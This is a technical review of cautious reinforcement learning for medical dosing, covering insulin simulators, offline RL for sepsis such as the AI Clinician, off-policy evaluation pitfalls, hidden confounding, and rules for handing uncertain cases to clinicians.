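Many insulin experiments use the UVA/Padova simulator, a set of equations for glucose and insulin with different parameters for each virtual patient. The US Food and Drug Administration accepts it in place of some preclinical trials. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* describes a full version with 300 virtual patients and a published version with 30, divided equally among adults, adolescents and children.

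Keramati and colleagues trained agents to choose one of six insulin doses after each of five meals, in a simulator that randomly altered each dose and delayed some. Both main agents maximised the average of the worst 25% of returns, but one tried new doses at random, while the other favoured doses it had seldom tried by giving them optimistic estimates of return. The researchers tuned the agents on one virtual adult and tested them on three others. Switching from random to optimistic exploration cut the share of training runs with severely high or low blood sugar from 11.2% to 4.2% for one adult, from 2.3% to 1.4% for another and from 3.3% to 1.7% for the third.

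Both agents were risk-averse, so these results show the benefit of faster learning, not of risk aversion. Keramati and colleagues considered a comparison with a risk-neutral agent uninformative because it has a different objective. But a doctor deciding whether to use a risk-averse agent would want to know how many severe lows it prevents and how much it worsens average glucose control.

Zhang and colleagues made a comparison closer to this, using a planner instead of a reinforcement-learning agent. Every five minutes, the planner simulates many insulin sequences for the next hour and gives the first dose of the best one. An ensemble of five networks predicts glucose. One version chooses the sequence with the lowest average cost. The risk-averse version gives extra weight to the worst 20% of simulated runs and penalises variance between the networks' predictions.

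| Ten virtual patients | Average cost only | Risk-averse |
|---|---|---|
| Time at 70 to 180 mg/dL | 74.8% | 77.6% |
| Time below 70 | 6.1% | 3.8% |
| Time below 54 | 2.4% | 1.2% |
| Time below 70, worst fifth of patients | 18.4% | 11.0% |
| The same, with 5% of sensor readings missing | 45.1% | 37.4% |
| Insulin per day | 47.8 units | 46.2 units |

The risk-averse planner did better even on average. If the networks' predictions were perfect, no other planner could have a lower average cost over the planned hour than the one that minimises it. The extra caution probably steered the planner away from doses whose harm the networks underestimated. (A later comparison in the article gives 7.3%, not 11.0%, for the worst fifth.)

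The evidence is weak, partly because the worst fifth is only two virtual patients and the comparison has no confidence intervals. In the run that Zhang and colleagues analysed, a separate safety rule, which limited each dose and how fast it could change, also altered every dose the planner proposed. The average change was 1.7 units per five-minute step, about ten times the average dose the patients received, so the rule may have affected the results as much as the attitude to risk did. When the limits were adapted to each patient's insulin sensitivity, the rule altered only 72% of doses, and time below 70 mg/dL fell from 3.8% to 3.2%.

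In another version, a reinforcement-learning agent suggested sequences for the planner to consider. This reduced time below 70 mg/dL in the worst fifth from 11.0% to 6.7%, but raised the average from 3.8% to 4.0%. Patients spent much more time below 70 mg/dL with three ordinary reinforcement-learning agents than with the planner. Those agents differed from the planner in more than how they handled risk, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of risk aversion.

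### The 2023 insulin trial

In *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023) tested a reinforcement-learning system on hospital patients in Shanghai. They trained it on the records of 12,981 inpatients with type 2 diabetes. One network predicts how a patient's glucose will respond to insulin. Another learns a dosing policy by trying doses against those predictions and by imitating the doctors in the records.

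Sixteen inpatients received the system's doses for up to five days. Doctors confirmed the doses twice a day and accepted 90.2% of the recommendations. Between the first and last 24 hours, average glucose fell from 200 to 155 mg/dL, and the share of time spent between 70 and 180 mg/dL rose from 61.4% to 85.5%. The share below 70 mg/dL was nearly unchanged, at 1.2% and then 1.3%, and no patient had severe hypoglycemia.

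The trial had no control group, and doctors had admitted these patients to improve their glucose control, so many would probably have improved anyway. None of the 16 patients had a severe low, but with so few patients, the true risk per patient could still be as high as 17% (the upper 95% confidence limit). Wang and colleagues called for a large randomised trial at several hospitals.

Their description of how the system chose doses includes no measure of uncertainty. The system compared sequences of doses for the next day and recommended the one with the highest predicted value. Its glucose predictions were off by 38 mg/dL on average in the internal test, so a reading predicted to be 100 could easily turn out to be below 70, but the system did not adjust the dose for this. Caution came from the penalty for low glucose, the system's imitation of doctors, and the fact that doctors could reject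 a dose. The penalty was the same for every reading below 70, whether it was 65 or 30.

### What a simulator cannot show

A simulator can give the same virtual patient two different doses and compare the results, which no trial can do. But it can show only harms that its equations can produce. Eastman and colleagues trained a chemotherapy agent on one average virtual patient and tested it on 200 others with altered parameters. The agent used bone-marrow measurements to adjust its doses and did better than conventional optimal control. But all 200 patients followed the same equations, whose tumour parameters came from mice, and the model left out age, sex and other illnesses.

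Estimates of rare harm depend especially on which disturbances the researchers simulate. For Zhang and colleagues' risk-averse planner, losing 5% of the sensor readings raised the worst fifth's time below 70 mg/dL from 11.0% to 37.4%. An unannounced meal with 90 g of carbohydrate raised it to 20.6%. Real patients also exercise, fall ill and have faulty pumps, and a simulator can't show how often these things happen together.

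The measured benefit of risk aversion depends on the same choices. Keramati and colleagues also used an HIV treatment simulator. Its original version had no randomness, so the policy with the best CVaR was the same as the policy with the best average. The two could differ only after the researchers added random variation, in an amount they chose, to the drugs' effectiveness.

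## Learning doses from patient records: caution where data are sparse

Offline reinforcement learning learns a rule for successive doses from treatment records, so it cannot try a bad dose and learn from the result, as a program in a simulator can. Hospital records contain little information about doses that doctors seldom gave, yet an ordinary learning method tends to favour those doses. Much of the medical work on this problem concerns sepsis, in which the body's reaction to an infection damages its own organs.

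### Why rare doses look best

Suppose 1,000 recorded patients in the same condition received a common dose, and 800 of them survived. Another ten received a rare dose with a true survival rate of 70%. The chance that at least nine of those ten survived is

10 × 0.7⁹ × 0.3 + 0.7¹⁰ = 15%

If nine or all ten of the patients given a rare dose survive, its recorded survival is 90% or 100%, and the program chooses it over the common dose, which is actually better. A rare dose given to ten patients, with a true survival of 70%, has about a 15% chance of looking better than the common dose. With 24 such doses, the chance that at least one looks better is 1 − 0.85²⁴ = 98%. Each estimate is correct on average, but choosing the highest one favors estimates that happen to be too high.

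Over a course of treatment, the Bellman equation passes this error back to earlier doses, because the estimated value of each dose includes the value of the highest-rated dose after it. If that later dose is overestimated by 20 points, any dose that leads to it is overestimated by almost as much. A neural network also estimates values for doses that no similar patient received, and there are no data to correct those estimates.

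An agent that learns in a simulator can correct an overestimate of a dose's value by trying the dose and getting a poor result. Keramati and colleagues could therefore give seldom-tried insulin doses optimistic values. Wanjari (2026), in *From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment*, explains that an offline agent, which learns only from existing records, can't make this correction, so its overestimates persist and spread.

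### Three forms of pessimism

Pessimism means lowering the estimated value of actions that the data cover poorly. One method trains an ensemble of networks and subtracts a multiple of their disagreement:

pessimistic value = mean of the networks' values − k × standard deviation of their values

This penalty concerns doubt about a dose's average result, unlike an aversion to bad returns, which concerns how much results vary between patients.

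The case for the penalty is a short proof. Suppose k is large enough that every dose's true value lies within k standard deviations of its mean estimate. Let L(a) be the pessimistic value of dose a and σ(a) the standard deviation, and let b be the dose with the highest L. Then for any other dose a,

true value of b ≥ L(b) ≥ L(a) ≥ true value of a − 2kσ(a)

The chosen dose can therefore be only slightly worse than any dose whose value can be estimated accurately from the data. A program that maximises the plain average lacks this guarantee, because one bad estimate can lead it to choose a poor dose.

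The proof depends on the standard deviation being a fair measure of the error. Suppose each network learns from a random resample of the records, and k is 2.

| | Common dose | Rare dose, 9 of 10 survived | Rare dose, 10 of 10 survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded survival | 80% | 90% | 100% |
| Standard deviation across resamples | 1.3 points | 9.5 points | 0 |
| Pessimistic value | 77% | 71% | 100% |
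| Pessimistic value from a posterior | 77% | 63% | 76% |

The penalty works when nine of the ten patients survived, but fails when all ten did. Every resample of ten survivors contains only survivors, so every network predicts 100% survival and there is no disagreement to penalize. The last row instead uses a posterior, with a prior that treats every survival rate as equally likely, and this selects the common dose in both cases. Real networks also learn from similar patients and would rarely agree exactly, but they can still agree because they all lack the same evidence.

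Conservative Q-learning changes the training instead. It adds a term that pushes down the values of all doses and pushes the recorded ones back up:

loss = ½ × average of (Q − target)² + α × average over states of [ ln Σ exp Q(s, a) − mean Q of the recorded doses ]

The sum runs over all available doses. For a single state and a single decision, setting the derivative to zero gives

Q(a) = y(a) − α × [ q(a) / p(a) − 1 ]

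where y(a) is the recorded average result, p(a) is the share of patients who received dose a, and q(a) is the share that the softmax function assigns to it. With α = 0.005, the rare dose with nine survivors drops from 90% to 67%, while the common dose stays at 80%. But the penalty depends on the dose's share of the records, not on the number of patients. If the hospital had 100 times as many records in the same proportions, 900 of 1,000 patients would have survived on the rare dose, and its value would still be 67%. A developer therefore has to reduce α as the data grow.

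The third method limits the choice to doses close to recorded practice. Batch-constrained Q-learning, which *medR* (2026) uses for sepsis, trains a network G to predict what doctors would do, and then picks the highest-valued dose among those that satisfy

G(a | s) ≥ τ × (probability of the most common dose)

With τ = 0.3, the program would exclude both versions of the rare dose, whatever their recorded results. Implicit Q-learning, a related method, never evaluates an unrecorded dose. It learns a value for each state, giving more weight to the better recorded results. Wanjari reports that the method can end up merely reproducing doctors' choices.

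### The AI Clinician

Doctors treat sepsis with intravenous fluids, which increase blood volume, and vasopressors, which narrow the blood vessels to raise blood pressure. The best-known attempt to learn these doses from records is the AI Clinician, described by Komorowski, Celi and colleagues in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2018). They developed it using records of 17,083 intensive-care admissions at a Boston hospital and tested it on 79,073 admissions from 128 other intensive-care units.

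1. They divided each patient's record into four-hour steps, covering up to 72 hours, and used 48 variables to sort each step into one of 750 states.
2. They divided the dose of each treatment into five levels, including none, which gave 25 combinations.
3. They counted how often each combination led from one state to another, and excluded transitions that occurred fewer than five times.
4. They gave a reward of 100 for survival and −100 for death, discounted later rewards by 1% per step, and calculated the policy with the highest average return.

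The exclusion in the third step is a simple coverage limit, which was necessary because the data were sparse. The 13,666 admissions used for training had at most 18 steps each, spread over 18,750 pairs of state and dose. Each pair therefore had at most about 13 records on average, and unusual treatments had far fewer.

The AI Clinician recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than doctors gave. In the outside records, doctors gave vasopressors 17% of the time, while its policy would have given them 30% of the time. When doctors gave a different vasopressor dose from the one it recommended, theirs was lower 75% of the time. Komorowski and colleagues estimated the average return at 84.5 for its policy and 56.9 for the doctors'. They also found that mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses matched its recommendations.

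The finding about matching doses is weak evidence. Doctors' vasopressor doses matched the policy's recommendations about 58% of the time. Doctors gave no vasopressor 83% of the time and the policy recommended none 70% of the time, so both must have chosen none at least 53% of the time. Most of the matches therefore come from times when a patient needed no vasopressor, and such patients are less ill and more likely to survive whatever the policy recommends.

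The estimated return of 84.5 is the most important and most doubtful claim in the study by Komorowski and colleagues. They note that the program had some laboratory results before doctors could have seen them, and they call for prospective trials. In *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Jeter and colleagues (2019) complained more broadly that many machine-learning studies in healthcare had received little oversight.

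### Estimating the value of a policy nobody has followed

No patient in the records was treated by the AI Clinician. To estimate how such patients would have fared, Komorowski and colleagues used importance sampling, which gives more weight to patients whose doctors happened to act as the new policy would:

weight = product over steps of (probability of the recorded dose under the new policy) / (its probability under the doctors' policy)

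The estimated value is the weighted average of the patients' returns, but few patients' doses match the policy for a whole course. If doctors chose the policy's dose half the time at each of 18 steps, only 1 course in 262,144 would match throughout, so even 79,073 admissions would probably contain none. If they chose it 80% of the time, 1.8% of courses would match. The records can therefore provide much more evidence about a policy close to current practice than about a very different one.

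Komorowski and colleagues assumed that doctors would follow the policy's advice 99% of the time, so that no patient's weight was exactly zero. But a single departure from that advice still makes a patient's weight very small, so a few patients can determine the result.

The reported figures suggest that a few survivors dominated the estimate for the AI Clinician. A survivor's discounted reward after 18 steps is 100 × 0.99¹⁷ = 84.3, and the middle half of the AI Clinician's estimates ran from 84.3 to 87.7. Unless the patients with large weights had unusually short courses, nearly all of them must have survived. In the outside records, 16.4% of patients died in hospital, which by the same calculation gives a return of (0.836 − 0.164) × 84.3 = 56.6, close to the 56.9 estimated for doctors. A change in fluids and vasopressors is very unlikely to cut deaths from 16% to almost none.

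The narrow range of 84.3 to 87.7 gives little reassurance because it comes from resampling the same records, so it doesn't reflect what would have happened to patients missing from them. Komorowski and colleagues also built 500 models and kept the one with the highest 95% lower bound on its value. Using a lower bound is pessimistic, but picking the best of 500 again favors models whose value is overestimated. The test on outside records corrects for this selection, but not for the scarcity of patients whose treatment matched the model's recommendations.

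Nanayakkara, Clermont and colleagues (2021), in *Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling with Deep Reinforcement Learning for Uncertainty Aware Control*, show how the method can give a high score to an obviously bad policy. For example, a program that never treats critically ill patients can look excellent. Doctors almost always treat these patients, so the records of those who died differ from the program's policy and get weights near zero, which removes most of the deaths from the average. The researchers also cite an earlier argument that every available method of this kind is unreliable for sepsis. They therefore published no estimate of their own policy's value.

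### Uncertainty for each sepsis dose

The AI Clinician either used a state-dose pair or excluded it. *Enabling risk-aware Reinforcement Learning for medical interventions through uncertainty decomposition* (Festor, Luise and colleagues, 2021) instead estimated both epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty for every pair. It used 752 states (the original 750 plus death and discharge) and the same 25 dose combinations. The network learns quantiles of the return. Disagreement about each quantile measures epistemic uncertainty, and the spread between the average quantiles measures aleatoric uncertainty.

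They first checked the method on small artificial grids. When they removed nearly all the data for one square of a 7 × 7 grid, its epistemic uncertainty rose. When they added a wind that pushed the agent off a cliff 20% of the time, aleatoric uncertainty was highest where the wind mattered most. In the sepsis data, epistemic uncertainty was mostly low in frequently visited states and high only in rarer ones. (The text counts visits in the hospital records, but the figure's caption counts visits under the learned policy, which would be weaker evidence about data coverage.)

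Festor and colleagues propose showing doctors a confidence score based on epistemic uncertainty and a forecast of how much the outcome could vary, based on aleatoric uncertainty. They do not use either to choose the dose, and they report no case in which a recommendation changed.

Nanayakkara and colleagues do put uncertainty into the choice. They used records of 18,472 patients, of whom 1,828 died, and made a decision every hour instead of every four. They reduced the choice to nine combinations, with three levels for each treatment, so that each would have enough data. Each combination gets a score:

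score = β × softmax(Q) + (1 − β) × G − λ × u

Q is the expected return, which softmax converts to a share between 0 and 1. G is the probability that a doctor would choose the combination, as estimated by a network trained to imitate doctors. The last term, u, is the model's uncertainty, measured by how much the predicted distributions of returns differ between networks trained on different samples of patients. A user who has little trust in the program can lower β, which moves the advice towards what doctors usually do.

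The table gives the average uncertainty for three of the nine combinations, among patients the networks had not trained on.

| | Patients who died | Patients who survived |
|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 0.362 | 0.086 |
| Low vasopressor, no fluids | 0.307 | 0.085 |
| Low vasopressor, low fluids | 0.268 | 0.085 |

With β = 0.8 and λ = 0.25, one of the illustrated settings, these averages give a penalty for patients who later died of 0.090 for no treatment and 0.067 for low doses of both drugs. Uncertainty therefore moves the advice towards treatment by about 0.02 points. The average contribution of expected return is larger, at 0.8 / 9 = 0.09, so the penalty would change only fairly close decisions. For survivors, the penalty hardly differs between combinations. Pessimism need not mean a lower dose, because leaving a dying patient untreated is an unusual decision with poorly known results,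 and a pessimistic program avoids such decisions.

Nanayakkara and colleagues show maps of the recommended doses with and without the penalty, but do not count how many recommendations the penalty changed. For patients close to death, the program consistently recommended vasopressors, whereas doctors gave them about 40% of the time, and less often in the last ten hours. It usually recommended low or medium doses rather than high ones. The single network trained on all patients had often recommended fluids for less severely ill patients, and combining the networks removed this recommendation.

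They also found that after seven passes through the data, the network greatly overestimated the values for a patient who was a few hours from death, so they used a version trained for only two passes. They had no reliable measure of which policy was best, and chose that version partly because its results made clinical sense.

Wanjari reports enough to put a lower limit on how many recommendations changed. His method adds a penalty to implicit Q-learning:

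new reward = reward − λ × max(0, U)

where U measures how far a recorded pair of patient state and dose lies from its ten nearest neighbours in the data. The closest 30% of pairs get no penalty. On the sepsis records, with 25 dose combinations, agreement with doctors fell from 68.7% to 64.2%, so the penalty changed at least 4.5% of recommendations. The average difference from the doctors' vasopressor dose rose from 0.496 to 0.572, and for fluids it rose from 0.02 to 0.046. These figures do not show whether the doses went up or down.

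A penalty meant to keep the program near its data therefore moved it further from the doctors. Wanjari regards this as active improvement, because the expected return of the program's choices rose from slightly below that of the doctors' choices to slightly above it. But the program itself estimates these returns, and pessimism is used because such estimates can be wrong. Agreement with the doctors over the last few steps of treatment rose from 75.0% to 86.4%, but closer imitation is not evidence of better survival.

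### Combinations of doses

A grid of 25 combinations treats all doses within a level as the same. *Reliable Off-Policy Learning for Dosage Combinations* (Schweisthal, Frauen and colleagues, 2023) instead uses continuous doses of several treatments at once. Two drugs can be safe separately and dangerous together, so a model that adds up their separate effects may recommend a harmful pair. The number of possible combinations also grows quickly with each added drug, which leaves many with few or no records. The paper's method has three steps.

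1. A network predicts the outcome for every combination of doses, given the patient's features. Its weights depend on products of functions of the individual doses, so the effect of one drug can change smoothly with the dose of the other.
2. A second network, called a conditional normalizing flow, estimates how common each combination is among similar patients. It does this by learning how to reshape a bell curve into the distribution of recorded doses.
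3. A third network learns the policy. It maximises the predicted outcome but may recommend only combinations whose estimated density is above a threshold:

maximise average μ(π(x), x), subject to f(π(x), x) ≥ ε for every patient x

Here π(x) is the recommended combination, μ the predicted outcome and f the estimated density. The threshold ε was set so that 5% of the recorded treatments had an estimated density below it. The program would therefore not recommend some combinations that doctors had used.

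They tested the method on two datasets with real patient features but simulated outcomes, so that the best treatment was known. One had 5,476 intensive-care patients and two ventilator settings. The other had 9,659 cancer patients, with 4,000 gene measurements each, and two simulated drugs. The table shows each policy's regret, which is how far its average outcome falls short of the best possible.

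| Model of the outcome | Ventilator, no limit | Ventilator, covered region only | Cancer, no limit | Cancer, covered region only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint dose network | 2.81 | 0.04 | 2.52 | 0.03 |
| Separate effect for each dose | 2.13 | 0.07 | 3.64 | 0.06 |
| Ordinary network | 0.02 | 0.03 | 1.94 | 1.78 |

The regret of the simulated doctors was 1.21 for ventilation and 1.06 for cancer. The joint network's recommendations were much worse than this existing practice without the coverage limit, and almost perfect with it. The ordinary network's regret of 0.02 was partly luck, because it came from the selected run out of five, and the average over those runs was 1.44. With the limit, all five runs had a regret of about 0.03.

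The cancer results also show that a poor model can choose doses badly even where the data cover them well. The ordinary network stayed within the covered region and still did worse than the simulated doctors, probably because the 4,000 gene measurements obscured the effect of the doses.

Schweisthal and colleagues also measured how much regret results from restricting doses to a grid. Even with perfect knowledge of every outcome, the best policy for ventilation had a regret of 3.32 on a 3 × 3 grid, compared with 0.96 on a 4 × 4 grid and 0.05 on a 5 × 5 grid. Nanayakkara and colleagues chose a 3 × 3 grid for sepsis to get more data per combination, but the added regret can outweigh the benefit of more data if the outcome depends sharply on the dose. The simulated outcomes may be more sensitive to dose than outcomes in real sepsis, particularly when doctors can adjust treatment every hour.

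Regret was near zero only because the covered region happened to include combinations close to the best ones. The method also handles only a single decision, not a course of treatment, and it assumes the records include every factor that influenced both the dose and the outcome.

### What doctors knew and the records do not show

That last assumption often fails. Doctors choose doses partly based on what they see at the bedside, which may not be recorded in a form that a program can use. A factor that affects both the dose and the outcome but is missing from the data is a hidden confounder.

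Suppose 2,000 patients look identical in the records, but doctors can see that half are severely ill. The doctors give a high vasopressor dose to 900 of the severe cases and 100 of the mild ones. The high dose raises survival by 5 percentage points in both groups.

| Survival | Low dose | High dose |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 mild cases | 90% (900 patients) | 95% (100 patients) |
| 1,000 severe cases | 50% (100 patients) | 55% (900 patients) |
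| All patients, as recorded | 86% | 59% |

In the combined records, the high dose appears to lower survival by 27 percentage points. With 1,000 patients on each dose, the standard error of each survival rate is under 2 points, so the networks in an ensemble would give nearly the same wrong answer. More records of the same kind would reduce the estimated uncertainty further. Penalizing disagreement between the networks would not help, nor would excluding doses with few records, because both doses are common.

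Nanayakkara and colleagues describe training data in which vasopressor use fell in the last hours before death. This may be because families sometimes decide with the doctor to stop aggressive treatment, but the data did not include these decisions. A program trained on such data may wrongly attribute the deaths to a lack of vasopressors. Nanayakkara and colleagues therefore warn that differences between their program's recommendations and doctors' choices do not show that the doctors were wrong.

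Trials support the worry about confounding. The systematic review *Early Vasopressor Initiation Before Complete Fluid Resuscitation in Adults With Septic Shock* found two adequately powered randomised trials of starting vasopressors early in septic shock, the most severe form of sepsis. Neither showed better survival when doctors started the drugs early in all patients. Studies of patient records had conflicting results, which the review attributes mainly to differences in how ill the groups were and to inconsistent definitions of "early".

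The records can also omit treatments. *Learning from the Unseen* (2026) compared policies such as always or never giving fluids, using 500 intensive-care stays with 20 decisions each. Its results suggest that allowing for unrecorded treatments can change the estimated value of these policies.

*Evaluating covariate balance for long time horizon Markov decision processes* (Spear, Pope and Sebire, 2026) applied a standard check to the sepsis records. It weighted each patient by the inverse of the estimated probability of the doses that patient received. If the model of doctors' choices is right and nothing important is missing, patients on different doses should then have similar average features. With the usual 25 dose combinations, weighting made the groups in the test data more alike for only the first two steps, and less alike after that. With fluids alone, weighting made them more alike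 for the first four steps.

Part of the difficulty is that 25 treatment combinations give 15,625 possible sequences after just three steps, so few patients share one and some weights become enormous. Spear and colleagues show that over long courses, two common ways of controlling the weights make them nearly equal, which is like not weighting at all, even though both seemed to restore the balance. They conclude that either the sepsis studies are probably biased or the check does not work over so many steps, and they argue that in either case the studies cannot be called statistically robust. Passing the check would not have proved the studies right, because it is a necessary condition but not a sufficient one.

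Testing a dosing policy on another hospital's records helps with some errors, but not with the bias that arises if doctors in both hospitals give more to patients who look worse. Both sets of records will then mislead in the same direction, and neither shows what would have happened at a different dose. Outside records can check a prediction, however, because they contain the outcome. *Interpretable machine learning models using early dynamic clinical features* predicts whether a patient's circulation will stabilise soon after vasopressors start. Its model ranked patients about as well in outside records as at the original hospital, though its predicted probabilities drifted modestly.

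*ABC'S of AI* examines OVISS, a model that recommends when to start vasopressin, a vasopressor that doctors usually add when the first one is not enough. The estimated reduction in deaths was larger than expected, which the article treats as a reason for caution. In trials of vasopressin and similar drugs, the risk of death was 0.95 times the risk without them (95% confidence interval 0.87 to 1.04). The benefit could still depend on timing and on the patient. *Modulation of the Vasopressin System in Distributive and Cardiogenic Shock* describes a trial with 778 patients that found no overall benefit. In less severe cases, 90-day mortality was 35.8% with vasopressin and 46.1% without it, but subgroup differences like this are often due to chance.

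Researchers can reduce some of these problems by describing the trial they would have liked to run and selecting records that fit it. Spear and colleagues observe that well-known reinforcement-learning studies of sepsis and ventilation have not done this. *Severity-stratified vasopressor-escalation strategies in septic shock*, a 2026 study by Zhang, Han and colleagues, does so for the choice of a second vasopressor, deriving its results from one database and testing them on another. The approach prevents errors such as counting survival time from different starting points, but it can't recover information that doctors never recorded.

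### When caution preserves poor practice

Pessimism can also keep a program from recommending a better dose. Suppose the true survival rate is 85% on a rare dose and 80% on the common one. Under the rule that subtracts two standard deviations, the program would need records of about 90 patients on the rare dose, with 85% surviving, before recommending it. If doctors follow the program, they will not give the rare dose to enough patients to produce those records, so the program will keep recommending the common dose.

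The proof given earlier does not exclude this, because it guarantees only that the chosen dose will be nearly as good as any well-recorded dose, and the well-recorded doses may all be poor. Komorowski and colleagues began from evidence that current use of fluids and vasopressors is suboptimal and probably harms some patients. A program that must stay close to current practice can correct inconsistencies between doctors, but it cannot correct a mistake that nearly all of them make.

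Still, the doctor treating the next patient has good reason to avoid a dose that only ten patients in the records received. A less pessimistic program would expose patients to doses chosen partly by chance, usually without a comparison group to learn from. A randomised trial can supply the missing evidence, with safeguards and consent procedures that a dosing program lacks.

One such trial, VASSPR, concerns the same decision as OVISS. According to *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic*, 13 hospitals in Utah and Idaho switch between two strategies in a random order. Under one, doctors add vasopressin when the dose of other vasopressors reaches 0.1 micrograms per kilogram per minute, and under the other they wait until it reaches 0.4. (The abstract has milligrams, which would be a thousand times too much.) The main outcome is death within 28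 days. Doctors may depart from the assigned strategy, but the assignment depends on the hospital and the date, not on how ill a patient looks. The records will cover both early and late starts, and comparing patients by assigned strategy will avoid the hidden confounding that affects ordinary hospital data.

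## Withholding a recommendation and handing over to a clinician

Dosing software can leave a doubtful case to a doctor or pharmacist instead of recommending a dose. But the patient then has to wait, and the clinician has to spend time on the case and may also choose badly. Hullman and colleagues therefore treat abstention as one more action in the decision problem and add a penalty for it to the final loss.

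### When handing over is worth its cost

Suppose a wrong recommendation costs L, a correct one costs nothing, and handing over costs c. If p is the probability that the recommendation is wrong, the expected cost of making it is p × L. The software should therefore make the recommendation only if

p × L < c, or p < c / L

This is Chow's rule, named after C. K. Chow, who studied the trade-off for machines that read printed characters. If a wrong dose has a loss of 100 and handing over has a loss of 10, the software should recommend a dose only when the chance that the dose is wrong is below 10%. If a dose counts as wrong whenever it puts the concentration outside the window, that chance at 75 mg/h is 0.2% for patient A and 39% for patient B, so the software would recommend the dose for A and hand B over to a clinician.

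The rule also determines how many cases to hand over. Suppose that among 1,000 patients, the software has a 1% chance of error for each of 600, 8% for each of 250 and 30% for each of 150.

| Patients handed over | Wrong doses from the software | Cost of errors | Cost of handing over | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71 | 7,100 | 0 | 7,100 |
| The 150 at 30% | 26 | 2,600 | 1,500 | 4,100 |
| Also the 250 at 8% | 6 | 600 | 4,000 | 4,600 |
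| All | 0 | 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 |

Handing over the 250 patients at 8% prevents 20 errors but costs more than those errors would.

When errors differ in severity, the software should compare c, the loss assigned to a handover, with the expected loss of its best dose instead of with a probability of error. Under the nine-to-one loss, that expected loss is 12.4 for A and 43.6 for B. If c is between these values, the software should recommend a dose for A and hand over B.

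### What happens to the patient next

"Handing over" can mean several things, and they have different costs.

| Response to doubt | What the patient gets | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Abstain | A dose chosen by the usual clinician without help | The clinician may be inexperienced or overworked |
| Defer to a named expert | A dose from someone chosen for this case | The expert may be slow to reach |
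| Fall back | A preset dose, immediately | The preset dose may not suit an unusual patient |
| Postpone | No final decision until more data arrive | The patient's condition may worsen |

Deferring to a particular expert requires some knowledge of what each expert does well. In *Conformal Set-based Human-AI Complementarity with Multiple Experts*, Paat and Shen (2025) use a model's prediction set to select which experts' answers to combine for each image. In simulations with recorded human answers, their method selected nearly the best group and classified images more accurately than simpler selection methods. A hospital would need similar records of its own clinicians' decisions, and dosing decisions often have no agreed right answer to score them against.

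A fallback dose has to suit the patients who will receive it, and they are not typical patients. A rate of 54 mg/h suits an equal mix of patients like A and B. If only patients like B triggered the fallback, that rate would be too high, and the preset rate should be 45 mg/h, the best rate for B.

Automated insulin pumps adjust the dose every few minutes, too often to consult a clinician each time, so they rely on fallbacks. After 20 minutes without a glucose reading, Insulet's Omnipod 5 enters a limited mode in which it stops responding to glucose. It then gives either the background rate programmed for manual use or the rate it has calculated from the user's recent insulin needs, whichever is lower. Medtronic's MiniMed 670G switches to a fixed "safe basal" rate when it lacks reliable readings, and returns control to the user after at most 90 minutes. Both pumps keep giving insulin during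 the fallback because someone with type 1 diabetes can become dangerously ill within hours without it.

The theory of three-way decisions covers postponement. Suppose a patient has an infection with probability p. Treating a healthy patient costs 20, leaving an infected one untreated costs 100, and postponing costs 5. The expected costs are:

- treat: (1 − p) × 20
- do not treat: p × 100
- postpone: 5

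The doctor should treat if p is above 75%, not treat if it is below 5%, and postpone in between. The loss from postponing has to include the harm done while waiting and any errors that remain afterwards, so it depends on how much a blood test would reveal. If that loss were above 16.7, postponing would never be the best choice, and the doctor should treat at once whenever p exceeds one in six. If an infection is progressing quickly, the doctor may therefore have no reason to wait, even when very uncertain.

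The same idea appears in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) suggested that an agent unsure of its reward could defer to a human or act cautiously.

### Cases that are hard for everyone

Chow's rule uses one fixed cost for every handover, although clinicians make more errors on some cases than on others. Suppose c now covers only time and effort, and the clinician's own chance of error is q. Handing over is then worthwhile only if

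p × L > c + q × L, or p − q > c / L

If an error causes a loss of L = 100 and each handover adds a loss of c = 5, the software should hand over a case only if the clinician's chance of error is at least 5 percentage points lower than its own.

| | Software's chance of error | Clinician's chance of error | Cost of recommending | Cost of handing over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual diet, known to the clinician | 12% | 4% | 12 | 9 |
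| Rapidly changing kidney function | 30% | 28% | 30 | 33 |

A rule based only on the software's uncertainty would hand over both patients, starting with the one whose kidney function is changing. The clinician can do little better than the software for that patient, whom more data or a cautious fallback would probably help more.

There is some evidence that people and models find the same cases hard. Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, found that people working without help were less accurate on items where the model produced larger prediction sets. People and the model did not always make the same errors, though. In a task with photographs of everyday objects, the model was much worse than people at recognising some kinds of object and better at others.

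Hullman and colleagues cite studies in which statistical models did better on average than human experts who had the same information. The case for handing over is therefore stronger when the clinician knows something the model doesn't, such as how the patient looks or what a relative has just reported. Given that extra information, the model's probability may be wrong even if it is calibrated on the recorded data, and the clinician could make a worse decision by adopting it unchanged.

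Clinicians' time also limits how many cases can be handed over. If software makes 200 dosing decisions a day and hands over 20% of them, a pharmacist who spends 15 minutes on each of those 40 cases needs ten hours. The later patients wait longer and may get less attention, so both c and q rise with the number of cases handed over. A hospital with time for only 20 cases should choose those where a clinician is likely to improve the dose most, which may not be the 20 most uncertain.

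Studies of abstention often leave out what happens to the patients for whom the model withholds a prediction. *Psychosis Prognosis Predictor* presents a model that predicts whether people with a first episode of psychosis will recover from their symptoms. The study discarded increasing numbers of predictions, starting with the least certain. Accuracy among the remaining predictions rose at each step, but fewer patients received a prediction that a clinician could use. The model's uncertainty estimates were therefore informative, but the benefit to patients also depends on how well clinicians decide the cases left without a prediction.

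### Keeping a default unless an alternative is clearly better

Software can also start from the fallback and abandon it only when it has good evidence for something else. *Learning When to Trust Medical Knowledge* (Zhang, Zeng and Xin, 2026) applies this approach to language models that answer medical exam questions. The fallback is the model's direct answer. Four other procedures produce alternatives, for example by consulting a retrieved passage or asking a second model to check the answer. A retrieved passage may be outdated or deliberately misleading, so using it can turn a right answer into a wrong one.

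1. For each procedure, 30 small statistical models, each fitted to a different resample of past questions, estimate the chance that its answer is correct.
2. Each procedure gets a score: its average estimated gain over the direct answer, minus 0.25 times the standard deviation of the 30 estimates.
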